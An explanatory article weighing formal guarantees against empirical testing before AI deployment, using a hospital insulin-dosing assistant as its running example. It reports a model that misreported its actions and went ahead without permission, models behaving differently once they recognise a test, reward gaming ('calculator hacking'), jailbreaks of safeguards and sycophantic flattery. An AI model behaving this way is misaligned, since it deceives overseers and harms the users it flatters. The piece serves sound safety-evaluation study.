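# Do AI systems need formal alignment guarantees before deployment, or is empirical testing enough?

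## What counts as a guarantee, and what counts as a test?

Deploying an AI system means using it on real cases, where its mistakes have consequences. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use and answers for the results. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much evidence of good behaviour is enough before deployment. Some hold that high-stakes uses need a formal guarantee, which is a proof that the system meets a written specification under stated assumptions, or a mathematically sound bound on the probability that it does. A specification is an exact statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Others hold that empirical testing is enough. Empirical testing means inferring how a system will behave from how it behaved in observed cases, whether in structured tests, studies of users, trials or monitored use.

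To see the difference, suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's chart and recommends an insulin dose, which a nurse then gives. Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too small a dose leaves the patient ill, and too large a dose can cause a coma or death.

For a deployer such as this hospital, alignment means that the system does what its users and the people it affects would accept, including in cases that nobody listed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar everyday definition from the Wall Street Journal: how well a model "adheres to what humans would like it to do". The newspaper was explaining why OpenAI had decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, neither of which is a wrong answer in the ordinary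 sense.

The hospital can list some of what it wants, such as no insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is already low. It will probably not think to list the patient whose lunch the kitchen cancelled because of a scan, or the chart that mixes up two patients with the same surname. An aligned assistant would do something acceptable in those cases too, perhaps by asking. Unlisted cases are a problem for both proof and testing, because engineers can only prove a property that somebody has written down, and can only test cases that somebody thought of or happened to collect.

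### Kinds of evidence, from the strongest down

The strongest evidence comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Proving that the assistant always recommends a good dose would require an exact definition of a good dose for every patient, which the hospital does not have. It is much easier to prove that the nurse's screen never shows a recommendation above 25 units. The engineers put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the screen to block any higher recommendation and call a doctor instead. This code is a run-time monitor, a simple component that checks a complex one in operation and overrides unsafe outputs. It is small enough to verify completely, and the proof holds whatever the model produces. The proof still assumes that the hospital runs the same code the engineers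 verified, that the model has no other route to the screen, and that the hardware works. It also does not show that doses under the cap are safe, since 20 units can kill a patient who needed 4.

A sound bound on probability limits how likely a failure is instead of ruling it out. To get one for dangerously low blood sugar, the engineers need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would describe how insulin, food and illness change blood sugar, and how uncertain each effect is. From it they might derive that a recommended dose causes a dangerous low at most once in 10,000 times. "Sound" means that the true probability cannot exceed the derived figure if the world model is right, but a sick person is hard to model accurately.

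A statistical confidence bound comes from sampling. Here it gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is the probability of an unacceptable outcome per use, per hour or per mile. Suppose specialists review the assistant's recommendations for 3,000 past patients, picked at random, and find none unacceptable. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of 3,000 clean cases in a row would be at most 0.999 to the power of 3,000, which is just under 5 percent. The hospital can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the specialists judged correctly and that future patients resemble the sampled ones. The second assumption fails if the hospital opens a children's ward. Distribution shift is the term for such a difference between the cases in the tests and the cases the system handles in use.

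The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of the failure. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a railway signal. Wrongly showing "stop" once in 10,000 hours might be tolerable, because it only delays trains. Wrongly showing "go" can kill people, so it would be tolerable only once in 100 million hours. That second requirement falls within ultra-high reliability, which means fewer than about one failure in 10 million hours.

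Most published evidence about AI models consists of scores from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model or system, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The assistant might answer 470 of 500 dosing questions correctly and resist 98 of 100 attempts to talk it into an overdose. Nobody picked those questions and attempts at random from the hospital's patients, so the scores give a failure rate for real work only if one assumes that the tests are representative of it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, itself a developer, doubts this assumption for single-prompt tests, a common type, because a model may respond properly to one prompt and still give harmful information after a user gradually shifts the context. Relying on scores also means assuming that the model behaves the same way under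 test as in use, which may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and changes its behaviour.

In a user study, researchers observe people using the system instead of testing the model alone. Twenty nurses might work with the assistant for a month under supervision. The researchers could find that nurses stop checking whether the patient has eaten, or enter a weight in pounds where the assistant expects kilograms. The National Research Council therefore treats people as components of the system. If a system is dependable only when its operators act in certain ways, the evidence should include the probability that they do so. Researchers who rely on a user study assume that the participants behave as they would unobserved and that other nurses, such as those on the night shift, resemble them.

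The last kind of evidence is a record of use, such as a year in another hospital with no reported harm. Its strength is that it concerns real patients. But treating it as evidence of safety means assuming that staff noticed and reported harms, that the developer has not changed the model since, and that the next hospital treats similar patients. The National Research Council warns that even several years of use by millions of people may not exercise every part of a complex program, and a new environment can expose weaknesses that did not appear in the old one.

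This order roughly ranks how firmly a conclusion follows from the evidence. Testing amounts to proof when a component has so few possible inputs that engineers can try them all, and a large, well-designed sample may deserve more trust than a bound derived from a doubtful world model. Highly ranked evidence also isn't necessarily relevant. The proof about the cap concerns a number on a screen, while the user study, which ranks near the bottom, is the hospital's only evidence before deployment about what nurses do.

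### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people need. GlobalSpec's extract from the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the two in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" For NASA, validation serves customers and users and includes how the system functions in its intended environment. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, uses the same distinction, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* describes validation as confirming that specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses". Verification in this broad sense includes both ordinary software testing and proof,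 with formal verification as its strictest form.

Software can meet its specification and still not do what people need, as happened in a 1993 accident at Warsaw airport that the National Research Council recounts. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy winds and aquaplaned. Its software kept reverse thrust disabled until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers had taken as the sign that the plane was on the ground. For nine seconds the plane was on the runway without both sides compressed, so reverse thrust stayed disabled. The plane overran the runway and hit an embankment, and a pilot died. The software had met its specification, but people needed reverse thrust to be disabled only in the air.

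The Council's remedy is to separate three kinds of statement. A requirement describes what should be true in the world, in this case that patients do not suffer dangerous lows. A specification, in the Council's narrower use of the word, describes what the software does at its own boundary, in this case that no number above 25 reaches the screen. Domain assumptions connect the two, such as that the glucose meter is accurate, the nurse gives the dose to the right patient, and the patient eats. Engineers can in principle prove that the software meets its specification. The step from the specification to the requirement usually cannot be fully formal, because someone who knows the ward has to judge whether the assumptions hold.

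The proof, the past cases and the nurse study check different things, so the hospital's assistant could pass one and fail another disastrously. An assistant that recommended 20 units to everybody would satisfy the proof about the cap but fail on the past cases. One that did well on the past cases, where the charts are tidy and complete, could still do harm on a ward where nurses enter yesterday's glucose reading. And one that passed both the past cases and the nurse study but had no cap might recommend 400 units the first time it received a garbled entry that appeared in neither.

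### Safety cases

A safety case is the usual way to combine such pieces. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers of cars and health technology have since adopted them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

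The hospital might claim that on its adult wards, with a nurse giving every dose, the assistant causes severe low blood sugar no more often than doctors' own prescriptions do. Its evidence would be the proof, the 3,000 reviewed cases and the nurse study. It would argue that the monitor stops gross overdoses, that the reviewed cases show smaller errors are rare, and that the nurses in the study caught most of those that remained. Writing out the argument makes its weak points easier to see. For instance, the reviewed cases would have to include enough frail patients, and somebody would need the doctors' own error rate for comparison.

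People leave out the argument surprisingly often. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object to calling a model safe because its developer tested it at the end of development and found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests.

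The method is harder to apply to AI models than to aircraft parts. As Lee and colleagues explain, nobody engineers a large model to a full specification of its behaviour. Developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. The developer may also update the model without the deployer's consent. If the developer updates the hospital's model, the 3,000 reviewed cases describe a system the hospital no longer runs. The proof about the cap still holds because it never depended on the model, which is a real but narrow advantage of guarantees. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

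### The two positions

Advocates of requiring guarantees compare AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which must pass exacting certification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems with as much at stake should meet standards at least as strict, and that tests alone cannot show that they do, because testers can miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated the model behind ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also depend on the assumption that test inputs resemble real ones, which fails when a hostile user searches for an input the testers missed or when the system can tell a test from real use. On this view, developers of systems above some level of risk should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, with its assumptions written down where regulators and the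 public can dispute them.

The case for testing is less often set out in full in print, and appears mostly in what companies do and ask for. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation and independent testing before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), though experts in the same article note that the rules could affect the companies' money and influence. The argument for testing doesn't depend on who makes it. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a general assistant, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice would be very hard to define formally. A proof of something narrower can give false comfort, as it would if a hospital mistook the cap for proof of safe dosing. Requiring the full proof would keep out a system that might make fewer errors than the tired doctors it assists. Evaluations,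 user studies and closely monitored use can catch failures that no specification mentions, and the deployer can then withdraw the system.

Computer scientists had much the same argument about ordinary programs decades ago, and in the AI debate the two camps agree more than you would expect from their slogans. Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so they do not require certainty. In some circumstances they even accept an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. They want a safety case with quantifiable guarantees, but allow it to use "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments", and they would keep funding cheap evaluations alongside more ambitious methods. The National Research Council would not call any software dependable without extensive testing, even if mathematicians had proved it correct. An advocate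 of testing has little reason to reject a proof that takes as little work as the one for the cap.

The two sides still disagree about how much evidence is enough at each level of risk. A proven cap, 3,000 clean cases and a month with twenty nurses might be enough for an assistant that advises a nurse, but the two sides tend to disagree about whether that would be enough for one that controls the insulin pump directly.

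## How much can testing show about rare failures?

The hospital's 3,000 clean cases supported a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, and the same reasoning gives a limit for any number of tests. It assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real use, which they often aren't, and that the result of one case doesn't affect the next. The limit is again the failure rate p at which the chance of n good results in a row is 5 percent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

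The 95 percent means that if a system's true failure rate is above 3/n, a tester will see no failures in n cases less than one time in 20. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is 3/n or lower also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more tests, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. If one of the n tests fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

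### Miles and conversations

By 2015 Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

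That is the easiest version of the task. Suppose the cars really are 20 percent safer than people, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it at 95 percent confidence. That takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, and a smaller improvement takes longer still. Injuries are a different matter because they are so much commoner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet could match the human rate with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which it would cover in two months. Test drives can therefore settle a good deal about crashes and injuries before release, but very little about deaths. (Waymo's driverless fleet has since driven far beyond these early totals, much of it in public service.)

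Conversations with a language model accumulate much faster than miles, both in testing and in use. One million faultless test conversations give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. If people then hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, that limit still allows 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but these tests can't show that. To be equally confident of fewer than one failure a day on average, the developer would need 300 million faultless conversations, with every answer checked. At any level of use, the number needed is three days' worth of expected traffic.

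How bad 300 failures would be depends on what the testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in this way under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also covers failures to refuse and gibberish. The gaps between models changed with the definition, and a count of expected failures means little unless the definition is given with it.

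### Flight software and its exception

Aircraft designers work with much lower failure rates than these because small risks add up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a critical flight system that fails on average once in a billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is still about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. The chance that some critical system fails is higher, since each aircraft carries many of them.

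In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for rates in this range, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected time to the first failure to 114 years, although engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of equipment this costly. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long, about 340 years without a failure on any of the 10,000 copies.

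Systems that receive inputs infrequently are an exception, which matters for AI. Flight software may receive ten inputs a second, so a 10-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer, and testers needn't wait a day between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected test time by multiplying the number of inputs in a mission by the time each test takes, then dividing by the tolerable probability of failure. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for ten inputs a second to about 32 years for one input an hour, 1.3 years for one a day and 16 days for one a month. They are not very hopeful about testing these slower systems, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody still has to determine whether each answer is correct.

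Language models remove much of the first difficulty. A developer who pays for the computing time can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so slow answers matter little. With 1,000 copies, the 32 years shrink to under two weeks. A use resembles the exception if each answer stands alone, there are not too many answers, and a program can check them. Reading dates off scanned forms would qualify if the tester has forms with known dates.

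The hospital's assistant only partly qualifies. Suppose it recommends 200 doses a day and the hospital will accept at most one unacceptable dose in a million, or roughly one in 14 years. Showing that it meets this limit takes 3 million test cases with no unacceptable doses. The model could work through 3 million charts quickly, if the hospital could find that many, but a specialist who spent one minute on each recommendation would need 25 working years to review them. An AI grader would be faster, but its mistakes weaken the bound. If the grader notices only half of the bad doses, a clean report on n cases puts the true rate below 6/n instead of 3/n. A clean report gives no bound on the rate of any kind of mistake that the grader never notices.

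Other uses fit the exception less well. A public chatbot has too many conversations to qualify. For an AI agent that works for hours with live software, each test takes hours and needs a realistic copy of everything the agent can touch. If an assistant controlled an insulin pump directly, every dose would change the next glucose reading, so a single trial would be a whole course of treatment. Engineers could simulate that trial only with the same world model of the patient that a formal bound requires.

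### Why debugging does not close the gap

Developers fix the failures they find, which improves the system. Littlewood and Strigini examine test records from a command and control system whose engineers repaired the program after each failure, and they show that each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was about 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had grown to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long.

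The likely reason is that some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testing finds these faults early, and removing them helps a lot. The many faults that remain each matter very little and take very long to find. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it again for a long time, so a careful tester restarts the count after every fix. The case for restarting seems at least as strong for a language model, since further training to remove one behaviour may alter others. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a run will be clean by luck. If a model's failure rate stays at 3/n, each fresh run of n tests has a 5 percent chance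 of showing no failures, and a developer who keeps patching and retesting has about an even chance of getting a clean run within 14 attempts. Anyone reading the final clean result should therefore ask how many runs came before it.

Suppose now that the program has stopped failing, and that the tester has no other information about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how likely it is to keep running without failure, assuming that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and that all rates are equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours give a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of surviving the next 9,000. In general, there is an even chance that the next failure-free period will be at least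 as long as the last, so a tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally plausible is unrealistic, but their conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. A short test run without failures contains little information about rare events, and better statistics can't add any. Anyone who wants to claim a failure rate much lower than 3/n needs information from outside the test.

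### What prior evidence buys

Bayesian statistics is the standard way to combine test results with other evidence. Before the test, the assessor expresses their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. That belief might be based on the developer's record with similar products or on a proof about one component.

An assessor's conclusion can depend almost entirely on prior belief, with the test adding little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure but is tested for only a thousand. They calculate what the assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude that the system meets the requirement. In one of the most favourable cases, the assessor already had to give the system a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised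 that to 50 percent. A good record with earlier products does not justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and the assessor knew nothing else about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

It is also hard to justify one exact prior over others that fit the same evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence after the test, and reports that level of confidence.

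An invented example shows how much this can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, it needs 30,000 clean cases. Now suppose an assessor has good grounds, before any testing, to be 90 percent sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90 percent exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean cases, the odds that the system is good enough are 9 to 1 multiplied by about e^(0.00009n). They reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, after about 8,300 clean cases.

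So solid prior evidence cuts the testing needed by a factor of three or four. This helps a hospital, but ultra-high reliability remains impractical to show by testing, because the factor stays about the same however low the target failure rate is. Weaker evidence does not reduce the testing. An assessor who starts out only 50 percent sure needs about 32,700 clean cases, slightly more than the simple rule requires, though the two kinds of confidence are not strictly comparable.

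*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that under this method, for some prior beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure can restore the required confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that one test result has no influence on another. It finds that if the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as more tests pass, roughly because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect from tests that mostly repeat each other. There may be reason to suspect the same of a million test prompts that a model generated from a few dozen templates.

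### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Unlike flight software, a language model can give different answers to the same query, so a tester can repeat the query many times and estimate the probability of a bad answer, even if the first answer was fine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses these estimates to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

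Researchers can try to forecast rare failures from a few hundred test queries. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour and keep the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that if p is the probability for the worst query, −ln p should shrink by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 goes wrong once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10,000 tries. Then −ln p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again, the worst of 10,000 queries will go wrong about once in 460 tries. After one more such reduction, the worst of 100,000 will go wrong about once in 60.

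Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including those with smaller test sets, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, an error that could mislead a developer into releasing an unsafe model. A simpler method that extrapolated from average queries was too low 72 percent of the time.

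Three limits on these results seem important. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, but a real model could give the same help in many different words. A smaller experiment that looked for useful content anywhere in the answer also gave accurate forecasts. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so the forecasts remain unproven for billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, which excludes attackers who learn from failed attempts. A deeper worry about any extrapolation of this kind is that the ten worst test queries can show how a familiar failure becomes more likely, but need not contain any trace of a failure with a separate cause, such as a rare phrase that sets off unusual behaviour.

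Most of the 2026 work tries to measure small probabilities directly, with fewer samples. It starts from the distinction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) between finding a failure and estimating its probability. Testers who search for prompts that break a model learn that it can fail, but not how often it will.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and show that asking once is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This technique, importance sampling,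 matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals and an AI judge of harm, which can be wrong. The estimates also depend heavily on wording, so a precise figure for one phrasing is not much use by itself. For one request to one model, an innocent rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

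Testers can also concentrate on difficult inputs. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, samples more of those, and then corrects for the imbalance. For models that err between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 questions, its estimates had a relative standard error of about 1 percent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. They then multiply the probabilities of the stages, so if one prompt in ten qualifies at each of three stages, the estimate is one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals, but they studied only overlong and repetitive answers to prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that their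 results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving developers the number they want, which is how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers, working at OpenAI, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count the bad replies. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across this and two earlier releases, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers expected "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, in 1.7 of every 100,000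 conversations and found it in 35.

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model, mainly because many rates hardly changed. When rates did change, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption, and it predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. That helps a developer decide what to fix before release, but it doesn't set an upper limit on any failure rate. For kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a new misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

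## Do test results carry over to real use?

OpenAI based its predictions of misbehaviour on real people's conversations with an earlier model. Most tests are less like real use. Testers write the questions, nobody acts on the answers, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Good results may fail to carry over because users handle the system badly or like answers that are bad for them, because conditions change or somebody attacks the system, or because the model behaves better under test. Better testing can narrow some of these gaps much more than others.

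### Users get less out of a model than testers do

A tester usually gives the model a complete question and grades the answer. A user may leave out an important fact, and then has to decide what to do with the reply.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK worked through one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally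 use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3 percent of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group.

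The conversations went wrong at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with real people, partly because they lacked information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and only 7 of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Second, participants had trouble picking out the right conditions from the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' choices were correct only slightly more often. On these figures, participants dropped the right condition about half the time a model had mentioned one.

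The model itself caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A test with a single wording of each scenario would probably miss this inconsistency.

Tests without human participants did not reliably predict how real users performed. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 percent where fewer than 20 percent of its users had answered correctly. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, which was better than real people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or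 all wrong about the course of action. Their scores on the course of action were only weakly related to real people's scores, and their scores on naming conditions were not related at all.

The participants weren't ill or frightened, and the models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether their users will. A model that asks more questions might well reduce the first loss, but more medical knowledge would do little about the second. Professional training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. So the hospital's review of 3,000 past charts can't replace its study of nurses. Trials like this one can close much of the gap, and they needn't be huge.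 Payments to participants came to about £3,000, not counting the cost of staff and doctors.

### The same model can be safe in one deployment and not in another

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They treat a deployed system's behaviour as a function of the trained model, everything built around it (such as instructions, memory, tools and the user interface), and the setting (including the users, the task and who supervises).

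Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but no test of the model alone can tell them apart because the model is the same in both. Evaluators can draw conclusions about a system's behavior from tests of its model only if they hold the other factors that affect behavior fixed or assume that those factors don't matter.

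This seems right, and it applies equally to a proof about the model alone. But it only shows that model tests are insufficient. They are still useful, as Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, because a model that doesn't know which drugs interact will be dangerous in both clinics.

The argument's practical importance depends on how much S and C change behaviour and how much existing tests already cover. In a study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, trained coders examined 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. None scored whether a system helps the user check its answer, for example by stating how uncertain it is. Only one scored the user's control over how the model reaches an answer, and it did so only partially. The researchers also ran three models under four sets of instructions and had coders rate 180 transcripts. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus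 4.7's average rating for such help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same instructions had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, which stayed at 0.33. A deployer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with its replacement. Because the coders rated only transcripts, the experiment doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

Companies already measure their deployed systems directly, through usage data and trials with real users. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that clicks, speed, returning users and completed tasks show whether the system serves the deployer's goals, but not whether users can check the answers or who has to notice and repair mistakes. They would welcome a standard version of what practitioners already do that also covers such things.

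The reply is convincing for companies that measure only commercial success. It is less convincing for the hospital, which could count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, an outcome that matters to the hospital and its patients. The developer of a public chatbot rarely has such a clear outcome to count, so it may rely on whether users seem pleased.

### Users may like answers that are bad for them

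OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

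The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The likely cause also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also judged the model partly by such ratings. If users reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and testing on their ratings makes the change look like an improvement. A larger A/B test would only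 have measured the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI concluded that it should sometimes block a release on the judgement of expert testers, even when the numbers look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial with volunteers for some updates. These changes should help with sycophancy, but adding a test for each known problem doesn't reveal problems that nobody has found yet.

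Bean and colleagues could detect harm because they compared people's decisions with doctors' answers instead of asking whether people were satisfied. A user study with an independent standard like this is good at finding common mistakes that appear within a session, such as missing information, confused units or good advice that people ignore. But it often misses rare ones. By the 3/n rule, 600 conversations without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. A short study also can't show whether nurses will stop checking doses after a year of good recommendations, or whether a lonely user will come to depend on a chatbot.

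### Fixed tests go out of date

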